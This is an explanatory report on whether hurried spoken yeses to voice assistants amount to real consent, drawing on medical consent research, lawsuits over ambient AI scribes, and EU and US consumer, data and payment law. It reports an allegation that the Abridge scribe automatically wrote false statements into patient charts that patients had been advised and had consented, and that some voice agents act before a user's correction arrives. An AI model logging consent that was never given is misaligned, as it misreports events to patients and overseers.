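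A second question can help if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. The table shows how often a yes is real after one question and after two.

| Share who mean yes | One check | Two, independent errors | Two, second repeats half of the first's false yeses | Two, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 98% | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% | 81% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 27% | 4% | 2% |

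These rates are invented, but the column for half-repeated errors has some basis: in the 2020 tests, manufacturers' servers accepted about half of the false wake words. The bottom row is closest to the Portland case. When nobody knows that the device has asked anything, the share who mean yes is close to zero, and even with two independent checks, a yes that the system hears is more likely to be false than real.

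Samsung's results suggest that real checks can be much weaker than the one in the invented example. With problem audio, the basic version at its stricter setting accepted 79% of real requests and 45% of false activations. Passing it multiplies the odds that a request is real by about 1.8 (0.79 ÷ 0.45), whereas a heard yes in the invented example multiplies them by 19.4 (0.97 ÷ 0.05). The comparison is rough, because Samsung was testing whether people had meant to activate the device, not whether they had said yes. Its false activations were also hard cases that had already fooled a wake-word detector, although any second check handles only what got past the first.

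Requiring two checks also rejects more real yeses, since only 94% would pass both (0.97 × 0.97). For an 85-euro charge, that seems acceptable if the second check is prone to different errors, as a tap on a phone would be. If it is another spoken question in the same noisy room, the cook may have to answer twice for little extra safety.

All these percentages are about whether the person meant yes. They leave out whether the person knew what it would cost.

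### Acting before a correction arrives

A misheard yes does no harm until the system commits to it by turning it into a stored fact, a plan or a request ready to run. Older voice systems, which chain several programs together, normally commit only after the speaker seems to have finished, but a full-duplex model, which can listen and speak at the same time, can commit while the person is still talking.

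Suppose the cook says "yeah" and, a second and a half later, "no, wait, is that the morning one?" At their average speeds in tests, DuplexSLA would already have sent the payment, after about 0.6 seconds, while the conventional chain would still have been preparing it, since it needed about 2.8 seconds. Older assistants' delays were tiresome, but they also gave people time to change their minds.

Tests of voice agents that use tools suggest that this is a real weakness. In one, reported by Xu and colleagues, agents called simulated services in response to 100 recordings from 12 speakers, full of hesitations and self-corrections. One real-time model scored 0.876 out of 1 for choosing the right tools but completed only 60% of the tasks on the first attempt. Some models failed because they committed to the original request before the speaker corrected it. In another evaluation, of 27 model configurations,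 the system that completed the most tasks was not the one that recovered best from interruptions.

Interruptions can also disrupt what the assistant says. In *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a full-duplex model. One mixed the user's speech directly into the stream the model generated its own words from, and the other kept the two apart. The mixed version answered questions better but was more likely to continue incoherently if it failed to stop when interrupted. A cook who talks over the offer might then hear garbled terms.

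Designers can keep much of the speed without committing early. One system that Xu and colleagues describe predicts the end of a person's turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead and starts preparing a response. This cuts the average delay by about half a second but uses 28% more computing on guesses. A wrong guess wastes only some processing. Another system plans a robot's movements well ahead but releases only a short stretch at a time, so it can cancel the rest.

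A flight agent could likewise find the seat and fill in the booking while the cook is still speaking, then hold the payment for a few seconds. Payment is harder to divide than a robot's movement because the 85 euros are charged all at once, and the charge may be impossible to undo. The pause also has to delay the payment itself, not only the assistant's speech.

A pause like this would let the cook cancel after a change of mind. It might also let them correct a misheard "nah" if the assistant said what it was about to do and the cook was listening. It would help little when the "yes" came from the television or the child, because the cook may not know there is anything to cancel.

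## Medical consent in haste, pain and emergency

A doctor who asks for consent face to face rarely mishears the answer, and the patient usually knows that someone is asking. Medical studies can therefore measure how much people understood when they said yes, without the errors that a microphone adds. Some patients in these studies answered while in labour or having a heart attack.

### What patients understand when there is time

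Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pooled 117 studies with 22,118 participants. Nearly all participants (97.5%) understood that their information was confidential, and 91.4% understood the nature of the study. About 67% understood that taking part was voluntary. Only 39.4% understood randomization, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, and 4.8% understood what a placebo was.

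The placebo figure looks too low to be typical. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested patients' knowledge instead of asking whether they felt informed, and the lowest result for placebos was 13%. Results for other topics varied widely. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 7% of participants understood the side effects, while in a trial in Botswana about 90% understood the risks. Some researchers tested people within an hour of the consent discussion and others up to five years later, so the results partly reflect memory.

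Pietrzykowski and Smilowska expect patients in ordinary care to understand no more than this, because trial staff probably explain things more thoroughly than staff in a busy clinic do. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

Patients are also poor judges of their own understanding. In an Argentine study in the same review, 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high when tested. *Broad consent in the emergency department* (2025) reports that 95% of patients said they understood a request to use their medical data, but for each part of the request, 10% to 16% later gave an answer that didn't match the record, mostly by leaving out something they had agreed to. *Understanding Informed Consent* (2026) describes a similar gap between how well Romanian patients thought they understood and how well they did when tested.

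The standard view is that people must understand all the material facts to give valid consent. Given these results, either much of the consent that hospitals collect is invalid, or valid consent requires less than that. Doctors often fail to achieve perfect understanding even with an attentive patient, so a voice assistant should not have to achieve it either. But a price is much easier to understand than randomization, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many people would understand a flight offer in a quiet room.

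### What improves understanding

Clearer forms help in some cases. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* (2024) reviewed forms written for one operation instead of for surgery in general. In a British project on two orthopaedic operations, specific forms raised understanding from 57% to 81% for one and from 58% to 82% for the other. In a randomized trial on prostate surgery, a specific form improved patients' estimates of the chance of a repeat operation but not their estimates of the other risks.

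Teach-back, in which patients say in their own words what they have been told, has more consistent results. Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, set out the routine for a surgeon:

1. Explain the operation, its risks and the alternatives.
2. Ask the patient to repeat them in their own words, presenting this as a check on the explanation and not on the patient.
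3. Correct whatever is missing or wrong.
4. Ask the patient to explain again, and clear up anything that remains.
5. Only then ask for consent.

Seely and colleagues tested teach-back with 34 volunteers who played patients considering gallbladder removal, with medical students as the surgeons. The teach-back group scored 8.4 out of 10 on a true-or-false quiz, while a group that the students only invited to ask questions scored 7.4. Only five volunteers, all in the teach-back group, knew that altered bowel habits are common after the operation. The volunteers were not in pain or facing surgery. The researchers had also told them to consent when asked, so the study can't show whether better understanding changes anyone's decision.

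The gain was larger in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (2020), which tested emergency patients on the instructions they received before going home.

| Patients with a gap in understanding | Usual discharge talk | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| On any of four topics | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| On when to come back | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| On any topic, at follow-up | 53.1% | 34.1% |

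Patients in both groups had the most trouble with the advice on when to come back. They may have failed to take it in partly because, like a refund rule, it matters only if something goes wrong later. About half of teach-back's advantage was gone by the follow-up.

Teach-back can have only a small benefit when patients are consenting to real operations. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (2022) found only three studies. In one, covering four kinds of operation, doctors used a computer program that prompted them to test patients before they signed, and average scores rose from 68.2% to 71.4%. In another, patients took a written test before spinal surgery and then discussed their answers with a nurse by telephone. They still knew more than other patients six months after the operation. A long conversation about a patient's mistakes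 may improve understanding more than a quick check at signing.

Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to emergency discharge talks that lasted about three minutes, and about two and a half minutes to the simulated surgical consultations, making both roughly 40 to 50% longer. Few doctors take that time. The same review describes trainee doctors who believed they used teach-back with 60% of patients but actually used it with 2.5%. After training, they used it with 53%.

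### Consent in labour

Many women decide whether to have an epidural, an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body, while they are in severe pain. *Issues of informed consent for intrapartum trials* (2006) lists reasons to doubt a decision made then. Contractions take a woman's attention, opioids make her drowsy, and she may be afraid to go against the people caring for her. But the paper also cites Jackson and colleagues, who surveyed 60 women in active labour who had not yet had an epidural, to test whether they could understand its risks. Jackson and colleagues concluded that the women were as able to give informed consent as other patients.

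Later interviews are less reassuring. *Patient perception of consent processes for epidural analgesia in induction of labour* (2025) reports that most of the women interviewed did not feel they had heard all the risks, benefits and alternatives, and that pain may have kept them from remembering what they heard. In *Women’s and midwives’ views on the optimum process for informed consent* (2023), none of the women who joined a study during labour could recall staff explaining it.

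Interviews like these can't show what share of the risks a woman remembers, or whether she understood them when she agreed. She may have understood the explanation when she made her decision, then forgotten it during an exhausting night. Being "as able as other patients" is also a modest standard, because other patients miss so much.

The evidence supports treating pain as a threat to understanding and memory, but not as automatically removing the capacity to consent. *Women's and midwives' views* takes a similar position, although the women and midwives thought labour could impair decisions. An epidural did not restore the women's attention, because exhaustion replaced the pain.

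The person asking for consent may not notice that the patient has not fully absorbed the explanation. *Women's and midwives' views* describes an earlier study of women whose placenta had not come away after birth. The researchers in that study thought their explanations had been clear and succinct, but the women said they had not fully absorbed them.

Sometimes staff do not ask for consent, or patients do not realize they have been asked. In *Informed consent to midwifery practices and interventions* (2024), a Swedish study, fewer than one in five women reported giving informed consent to everything midwives did during the pushing stage of labour. The figure was 20% for episiotomy, a surgical cut to widen the vaginal opening. Women who had consented to everything felt safer and more in control. Consent may have caused some of this, but calmer births may also have made women feel this way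 while giving midwives more time to ask.

### Consent during a heart attack

Williams, French and White (2003), in *Informed consent during the clinical emergency of acute myocardial infarction*, studied 399 people whom doctors had invited, during a heart attack, to join the HERO-2 drug trial. The researchers worried that fear, pain and morphine would prevent patients from understanding the request.

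Few patients read the information sheet. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* (2015), a review of emergency research, reports that in one heart-attack trial, 19% of the 367 patients who agreed to take part had read it, as had 8% of the 32 who refused. Understanding the sheet also required more education than most of them had. In a second heart-attack trial, 28% of participants had read the sheet, compared with 7% of those who did not take part.

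*The REFLO-STEMI trial comparing intracoronary adenosine, sodium nitroprusside and standard therapy*, the plan for a later trial, reports that people who refused HERO-2 were also less likely to say they had understood the written material, even partly. So a hurried refusal can be as poorly informed as a hurried agreement. Its consequences are different, though, because a patient who refuses still gets ordinary treatment and a cook who refuses keeps the 85 euros. But if the airline has cancelled the original flight, a careless "no" could also leave the cook worse off.

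The REFLO-STEMI plan cites another heart-attack trial in which 95% of patients remembered receiving spoken information and 37% remembered receiving the form. Patients may remember an explanation without having understood it, though. *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)* (2023) tested 18 heart-attack patients and found that those who had heard the information knew more about side effects (71% against 33%), while those who had read it knew more about the purpose of the study (67% against 42%). With so few patients, either difference could be due to chance.

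The case against speech therefore depends on how well the person could have read a written explanation. A short spoken explanation may be the only kind that someone can follow if they are too ill to read, or if their hands and eyes are busy at a stove. In *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction* (2020), 88% of patients thought that a short spoken explanation had been adequate, though they were judging their own understanding.

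### Treating first and asking later

A person having a major stroke may be unable to speak, and by the time a relative arrives it may be too late for the treatment to work. Researchers can then use deferred consent, in which they assign the patient to a treatment, start it, and afterwards ask the patient or a relative for permission to continue and to use the data. In contrast, when a voice assistant defers a consent question, it also delays the action.

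*Patient and proxies' attitudes towards deferred consent in randomised trials* describes deferred consent as suited to emergencies in which the treatment will work only if it starts very soon. *Issues of informed consent for intrapartum trials* accepts it when there is very little time between diagnosis and the start of treatment, or when the patient is clearly incapacitated. It adds that being in labour is not enough to justify deferring consent. Consent may be deferred only when the emergency and the patient's condition make it difficult to ask, not for a researcher's convenience.

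The obvious objection to seeking consent after treatment is that the patient never had the chance to decline the first dose, though a later yes can still authorize further treatment and the use of records. Most of the heart-attack patients in *Patient experience of the informed consent process* opposed being asked only after treatment and wanted to be involved before it.

Defenders reply that a rushed question may offer little real choice and can burden the patient. In *Emergency Consent* (2019), based on interviews held years after heart-attack and stroke trials, 26% of the heart-attack patients said they would have preferred not to be asked. *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* (2020) argues that emergency research can be ethical even when participants do not understand it. If so, patients need other protections, such as an independent committee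 that reviews the risks and a doctor obliged to act in their interest.

Defenders can also point out that most people who have been through deferred consent accept it. In *Patient and proxies' attitudes towards deferred consent*, 20 of 23 stroke patients and relatives found it acceptable. In *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (2026), 26 of 32 people thought it was appropriate in a cardiac arrest trial. Both groups were small, and the stroke researchers interviewed only people who had given consent, which left out anyone who had refused.

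Consciousness probably explains why heart-attack patients disagree with the others. Someone in cardiac arrest is unconscious, whereas many people having a heart attack can talk and may resent a doctor who bypasses them. A cook is in the same position as these heart-attack patients. The REFLO-STEMI plan offers a compromise for such patients. Doctors give a short spoken explanation before treatment, then provide a detailed leaflet and ask for written consent once the patient is stable.

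### Asking twice

For planned operations, surgical guidance favours discussing the procedure with patients well before the day, because those about to go into theatre may be anxious or in pain. They have also taken time off work and can see the staff waiting, which makes it harder to back out. An earlier appointment gives them time to compare alternatives, talk to their family and think of questions.

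A second, shorter conversation on the day then confirms that the patient still wants the operation and that nothing important has changed. This is a poor time to explain the operation from scratch, but consent given in the first conversation may be out of date by then. For example, a woman who learned about epidurals in early pregnancy can't know how she will feel twenty hours into labour, but by then she is in no state to hear about the risk of nerve damage for the first time. The UK's Association of Anaesthetists recommends giving advice at both points, according to *Patient perception of consent processes for epidural analgesia*.

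Early discussion is sensible, but there is less evidence for it than one might expect. *Factors Influencing the Quality and Extent of the Informed Consent Process* (2024) found no substantial difference between Omani patients who heard the details in an outpatient clinic and those who heard them on the ward. But the comparison relied mainly on patients' own accounts of the process, and patients tend to overrate their understanding. Forgetting is a more serious problem for early discussion. In the emergency-department study, the share of teach-back patients with a gap in their knowledge almost tripled by the follow-up, so the second conversation has to repeat the main facts as well as ask whether the patient still wants to go ahead.

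### Spoken consent for ambient scribes

Ambient scribes are a form of ambient AI that records a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Large numbers of patients are already asked for spoken permission, usually at the start of an appointment, when they are thinking about their symptoms.

Clinics ask for consent to recording in different ways. In the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025), clinicians confirmed consent with the patient and everyone else in the room before they started recording. Doctors in a Saudi study, *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (2026), asked aloud and noted the answer in the medical record, because paper forms would have disrupted their work. The palliative-care doctors in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) chose spoken consent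 because some patients would have struggled to sign. The Kansas medical centre in *Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence* (2025) requires written consent, although state law does not require the patient's consent to recording.

In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) looked most closely at how patients are asked for consent. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians at a New York medical centre and surveyed 103 patients who had experience of the tools. After a brief description of the scribe, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to its use. When the description also covered the AI features, data storage and the company's involvement, 57 (55.3%) agreed. At least 27 people therefore changed their answer because of facts the short description left out.

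Between 96% and 98% of the patients rated how the clinic would use the audio, where it would go and who could hear it as important to their decision. A short request gets more agreement partly because it leaves these facts out. But a long list of disclosures can also make an ordinary tool sound dangerous, which may explain some of the drop in agreement. One doctor told Lawrence and colleagues that asking at all made some patients suspicious. The patients were also mostly graduates answering a survey, and they saw the two versions as part of one study.

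Patients in real appointments hardly ever refuse. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused across more than 2.5 million uses. Kaiser told patients through signs or a spoken explanation, so it may never have asked some of them directly. A doctor in the New York study suggested another reason, asking, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Another doctor said patients often reply "Oh yeah, go ahead", much like the cook's "yeah".

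Lawrence and colleagues did not time these conversations, so it is unknown how much time a fuller explanation would add. Clinicians were certainly concerned about the time. One, who counted every second of a visit, called consent plus an explanation a waste of time. Others wanted reception staff or the clinic's website to ask for consent. Lawrence and colleagues propose giving patients information before the visit and getting a short confirmation in the room. They also suggest letting patients accept the scribe for routine visits but not for subjects such as mental health. According to a news story quoted in Briefly's *Does AI belong in the exam room*, UC San Diego Health already does something similar, asking for written consent once a year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit.

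### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

A consent conversation is easy to skip, and a scribe can make it look as if it happened. This is the central allegation in a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group that began using a scribe called Abridge in April 2025. Jose Saucedo, the patient who is suing, had an appointment that July and says he learned of the recording only when he read his notes. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports his claim that Abridge automatically added false statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented".

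Saucedo estimates in his complaint that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. He also says that Sharp apologized to him and told him the audio could stay on the company's servers for about a month. He filed the case in San Diego Superior Court in late November 2025, and *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, in Becker's Hospital Review, calls it one of the first such cases. He wants damages, corrected records and an order that Sharp use the tool only with proper consent.

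Sharp has not publicly answered the allegations. It told a reporter that patient safety and privacy are its "top priorities at all times" and that it could not comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax. News outlets had reported no ruling or settlement by early December 2026, so the claims remain unproven.

Other patients have since brought similar cases. TechTarget reported on an April 2026 suit accusing the Californian groups Sutter Health and MemorialCare of using Abridge without consent. In November, O'Brien (2026) described another suit, under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*. The same month, Van Alstin reported in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio had been sued for allegedly letting Abridge take recordings to improve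 its products.

If Saucedo is right, the sentence in his chart was standard text and not a report of anything he said. A voice assistant could similarly log "user approved fare and conditions", which is evidence only that the software reached a certain step. The words the assistant spoke and a recording of the reply would be much better evidence, although keeping them raises privacy problems.

### From the clinic to the kitchen

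Bodily risk justifies more effort than most purchases do. Two extra minutes of teach-back are reasonable before surgery, but few people would put up with them to change a flight for 85 euros. The principle behind teach-back still applies to smaller purchases. A person's account of the terms is better evidence that they understood than their assurance that they did.

Doctors also have a professional duty to put the patient's interests first, and can lose their licence if they don't. That duty makes it more tolerable for a patient to agree without following everything. The company behind a shopping assistant may earn money when the customer says yes, so the customer has less reason to let it decide which details to leave out. The scribe survey illustrates the risk, because more people agreed when the request was shorter.

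A person asking for consent can see a patient wince or drift off, and can pause until the patient recovers. Most smart speakers are much worse at this. But a doctor is probably harder to refuse than a machine, so low refusal rates in clinics don't show how often people would accept a voice assistant's offers.

Even a frightened heart-attack patient usually knows that the doctor wants an answer, and the conversation is about the illness. The cook is busy with something unrelated and may not realize that the voice assistant asked a question. So the medical figures probably understate how often a spoken request fails completely, even if they overstate how hard it is to understand a price.

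The cook's difficulty is also much easier to fix. A doctor can't wait until a woman is no longer in labour to ask for her consent, or put off treating a blocked artery until a quieter moment, but a voice assistant can usually ask about a flight change later.

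## What the law requires of consent given by speech

Someone who says a hurried "yeah" while cooking may accept a contract, authorize a payment, and permit a company to record them or use their personal data. Separate laws govern each of these, so the same word can be valid consent for some of them but not others.

### Consent to the use of personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and people must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of national privacy regulators, publishes guidance on what these words mean. This guidance does not bind courts, but it shows how the regulators who issue fines interpret the law.

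Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), consent is freely given only if the person can refuse or withdraw it without losing out. The cook's consent would not be freely given if the assistant refused to change the flight unless the company could also use the recording for advertising. Consent is specific only if people can accept one purpose and reject another, so a single "yeah" can't cover both advertising and training a speech model. For consent to be informed, people need to know at least who wants the data, which data they want, what it is for, and that consent can be withdrawn later.

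The GDPR requires consent to be unambiguous, which rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and merely continuing to use a service. A spoken yes can qualify, because the GDPR's preamble lists an oral statement among the ways to consent. But the EDPB expects companies to make consent distinguishable from other behaviour. It rejects scrolling down a web page as consent because people scroll for other reasons. The same reasoning would exclude an "mm-hm" that may only mean the person cooking is listening.

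The information is awkward to deliver aloud. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) do not exempt companies whose devices lack screens. Spoken information has to be concise and clear, people should be able to hear it again, and the company can also email a link. The board said that almost every voice assistant relied on a companion screen, and took this as a sign that digital systems were not yet ready for voice alone.

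A company that relies on consent must be able to prove it. The EDPB suggests keeping details of the session, a copy of the information the person received, and a description of how the consent process worked at the time. The company cannot merely point out that it configured its system correctly. A standard sentence like the one at issue in the Sharp HealthCare lawsuit would therefore not be sufficient proof.

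The phone company Orange România kept copies of customers' identity documents and said the customers had agreed to this aloud before its sales staff ticked a consent box for them. In 2020, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that a signed contract containing such a box did not prove consent if the company had ticked the box before the customer signed.

The EDPB also warns companies not to collect more data than they need to show that someone consented.

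Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a festival lets customers accept marketing with one click but makes them phone a call centre during business hours to withdraw. This breaks the rule even though the call is free. By the same logic, a person who consents through a speaker should be able to withdraw the same way.

Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, describe earlier research that found Alexa's spoken consent feature fell short of legal requirements because people gave and withdrew consent through different steps. The researchers also criticized the eight-second limit for answering, since time pressure makes a choice less free.

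### Sensitive data and voice recognition

Some data, such as health data, requires explicit consent, meaning the person must expressly state their agreement. The EDPB gives the example of an airline asking a passenger about her health to arrange help with boarding. If the cook had a similar arrangement, moving it to the 7:40 flight could mean sharing health data with a new company, and saying "yeah" to the flight would not be explicit consent to that sharing.

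People can give explicit consent by telephone if the company gives them fair and clear information and asks for a specific confirmation, such as pressing a button or saying yes. The EDPB accepts that speech alone could be enough in theory, but warns that companies may struggle to prove they met all the conditions. Seymour and colleagues doubt that Alexa's spoken consent feature would meet the standard for explicit consent.

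A system that identifies a person by voice also needs that person's explicit consent, because it processes biometric data. The company should offer another way to identify them. To pick out the cook, the system may also have to analyze the child's voice. When a company relies on consent to process a child's data, a parent has to give or approve that consent if the child is under 16. Individual countries can lower this age limit to 13.

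The EDPB proposes that assistants switch on voice recognition only when a user starts it, for example by answering yes to "do you wish to be identified". An assistant would therefore need separate permission to use the technology that could tell an adult's "yes" from a child's.

### Why consent is often the wrong basis

The flight change itself usually needs no GDPR consent. Companies can process personal data on any of six legal grounds, including that they need the data to perform a contract with the person. An airline needs a passenger's name to carry them. Asking for consent to use it would offer a false choice, because the passenger could not refuse and still fly.

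The EDPB considers consent inappropriate when a contract actually requires the data. A company that has chosen consent can't switch to another legal ground when the consent turns out to be invalid. In its guidance on voice assistants, the board applies the contract ground to capturing, transcribing, interpreting and answering a registered user's request. It adds that agreeing to a contract is different from consenting under the GDPR, although people may use the same word for both.

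Amazon's sample dialogue for developers, which Seymour and colleagues reproduce, shows how easily consent to share data can be confused with agreement to a purchase. A user asks for a ride to the Space Needle in Seattle. Alexa asks permission to share the user's name, location and mobile number with the ride company, and the user says "I approve". Alexa then states a price of fifteen dollars and asks whether to book, and the user says "Yes".

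The second answer accepts a contract. By the EDPB's reasoning, the first may not be needed as GDPR consent, since a driver can't pick someone up without knowing where they are. Asking the first question may still be useful as a warning about where the data is going, but each extra question adds to approval fatigue, a risk the EDPB acknowledges.

The contract ground does not cover advertising or improving the speech model, and it is less certain when the assistant speaks first. A separate EU privacy law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a company reads data from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. The board's guidance describes assistants that wait for a wake word. A cook who had asked the assistant to watch for flight changes has probably requested the service, but an unprompted offer is harder to fit into the exception.

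The EDPB thinks it "highly unlikely" that a false activation could amount to valid consent, and tells companies to delete the recording as soon as they discover the mistake.

### Buying something aloud in the EU

The main EU law on buying at a distance is the Consumer Rights Directive, formally *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011). Suppose first that the assistant offers the cook a new frying pan for 85 euros.

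A seller normally has to provide a long list of information before the sale. If the means of communication leaves little space or time, the seller can use it to give a shorter list and supply the rest in another suitable way. The short list covers the product's main features, the seller's identity, the total price, the right to withdraw, and how long the contract lasts and how to end it. A voice assistant selling a pan could read that list aloud in perhaps fifteen seconds.

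For orders placed electronically, the seller must also make sure the customer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay. If the customer orders by pressing a button or using "a similar function", the seller must label it "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the seller fails to do this, the order does not bind the customer.

The CJEU applied the rule strictly in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a case about a hotel booking. It held that only the words on the button count, not the circumstances around it. A spoken order has no button, but it would be hard to argue that "Shall I?" is clearer than the label on a booking page. "Do you want to order this and pay 85 euros?" would be much safer.

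For sales by telephone, member states may also require the seller to confirm the offer and make the contract binding only once the customer has signed it or agreed in writing. In countries that use this option, a spoken yes on the phone does not by itself bind the customer. The directive does not specify whether a conversation with a smart speaker counts as a telephone sale.

The buyer of a pan also usually has 14 days to withdraw. Since June 2026, online shops have had to offer an electronic function for doing so. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* says this is meant to make withdrawing as effortless as buying. The function's name must be easy to read, which is another requirement that presupposes a screen.

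The flight gets far less protection because the directive exempts passenger transport from most of its rules, including the pre-sale information list, the option of written confirmation and the right to withdraw. But the rule about acknowledging an obligation to pay still applies. If the assistant never made clear that "yeah" would commit the cook to paying, the cook may have a good argument that the order is not binding, even though the fare is non-refundable. But a court would first have to treat the paid change as a new order rather than an adjustment to the old one.

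The EU's E-Commerce Directive also requires online sellers to give consumers a way to find and correct input errors before they place an order. An assistant that acts on the first syllable it hears gives them no such chance. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from leaving out important information if this is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The test takes account of a medium's time limits, but those would hardly excuse failing to tell the traveller that the airline would rebook them for free.

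### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may soon be replaced. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would repeal the directive, carry over its substance and add new rules for digital selling. It comes with a separate proposal to amend the Consumer Rights Directive.

According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A similar ban already applies to online platforms, but this one would cover every trader with an online interface. The Commission could add to a list of forbidden designs without new legislation and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border violations.

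An assistant that repeatedly offered paid upgrades while its sensors showed that the user was driving might break such a rule. But the proposal is not law. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it, and the rules would start to apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the act would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

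### Approving the payment

EU law treats accepting an offer and authorizing a payment as separate steps. When someone starts an electronic payment, the second Payment Services Directive normally requires strong customer authentication. The payer has to prove who they are with at least two independent factors of different kinds, chosen from something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a registered phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

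For remote payments, the authentication must also produce a code tied to a particular amount and payee. Under the EU's technical standards, the payment provider has to make the payer aware of both, and the code stops working if either changes. An approval for 85 euros to the airline can't be used to pay the airline 95 euros, or to pay 85 euros to a travel agent.

A spoken yes does not satisfy this requirement on its own, because anyone can say "yeah". The voice itself might count as one factor, since the European Banking Authority listed voice recognition as a possible biometric factor in 2019. But the system must be very unlikely to accept the wrong person, and smart speakers' voice profiles were not designed to ensure that. A spoken PIN could be a second factor, but the EDPB points out that other people in the room would hear it. A registered phone is more practical. An assistant could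 in principle combine a voice match with the phone in the cook's pocket, provided it stated the amount and the payee.

Even that combination would do nothing about the refund rule, because the code covers only the amount and the payee.

The payment might not need strong authentication. Payments of up to 30 euros can be exempt, within limits on how many a person makes in a row or how much they add up to. The flight costs 85 euros, which is too much for that exemption, but a provider with a low enough fraud rate can also exempt remote payments of up to 100 euros that it judges low-risk. In that case, the payment could go through after only a "yeah".

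In exchange, a provider that does not require strong authentication takes on more of the risk, because the payer then bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. A record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove that the payer agreed. So if the "yes" came from the television, the cook should get the money back from the bank, even if the airline refuses a refund. A cook who said "yeah" without hearing the price has a less certain claim, because lawmakers wrote these rules mainly with stolen cards and passwords in mind.

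### American rules on spoken agreements

Few federal regulations apply specifically to voice-activated technology, as The Regulatory Review's *Hey Siri, Are You Regulated?* notes. Americans who buy by voice depend mostly on general laws about electronic contracts and telephone sales.

The E-SIGN Act of 2000, the main federal law on electronic contracts, defines an electronic signature to include a "sound" that a person adopts with the intent to sign a record. A recorded "yeah" could therefore be a signature if the cook meant it as one, but not if the cook was answering the child.

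E-SIGN is stricter about disclosures that other laws require companies to give consumers in writing. A company can send these disclosures electronically only if the consumer agrees in a way that reasonably shows they can open them. Speech, or a recording of speech, generally does not count as an electronic record for this purpose. If a law required fare conditions to be in writing, an assistant could not comply by reading them aloud. This does not invalidate spoken contracts in general, because many contracts do not have to be in writing.

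Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a person who makes an error while dealing with a company's automated system can undo the result only if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, they report it promptly, and they don't keep the benefit. This could help a cook who said "yeah" by mistake. If the software misheard "nah" as "yeah", the cook can make the simpler argument that they never agreed.

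The most detailed American rules on spoken permission are in the Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule. Before a customer agrees to pay, a telemarketer must disclose the total cost, any important restrictions, and any no-refund policy. The seller also needs the customer's express informed consent before charging them.

For some payment methods, though not ordinary credit and debit cards, the seller needs "express verifiable authorization". It can get this in writing or in an audio recording. The recording has to show that the customer agreed to the charge and that they received the following details:

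- what they are buying
- the number, dates and amounts of the payments
- their name and the account the money will come from
- a telephone number for questions
- the date of the authorization

The rule is stricter still when the seller already has the customer's account details. The telemarketer must identify the account clearly enough for the customer to recognize it, and get express agreement to charge it. If the offer is a free trial that turns into a paid subscription, the customer must also give at least the last four digits of the account number, and the seller must record the whole call.

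Voice assistants usually hold a saved card, so they create the same risk of charging someone who never gave card details for that purchase. But the rule covers telephone sales campaigns, and a conversation with a kitchen speaker is probably not one. The Commission also has no authority over airlines, although the rule can cover companies that sell on their behalf.

### Permission to record the answer

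A recording kept as proof of spoken consent may itself be unlawful. Under the one-party consent rule in US federal law, a person can record a conversation they are part of, or allow somebody else to, unless they do it to commit a crime or another wrongful act. About a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, generally require consent from everyone in a private conversation, though the details vary.

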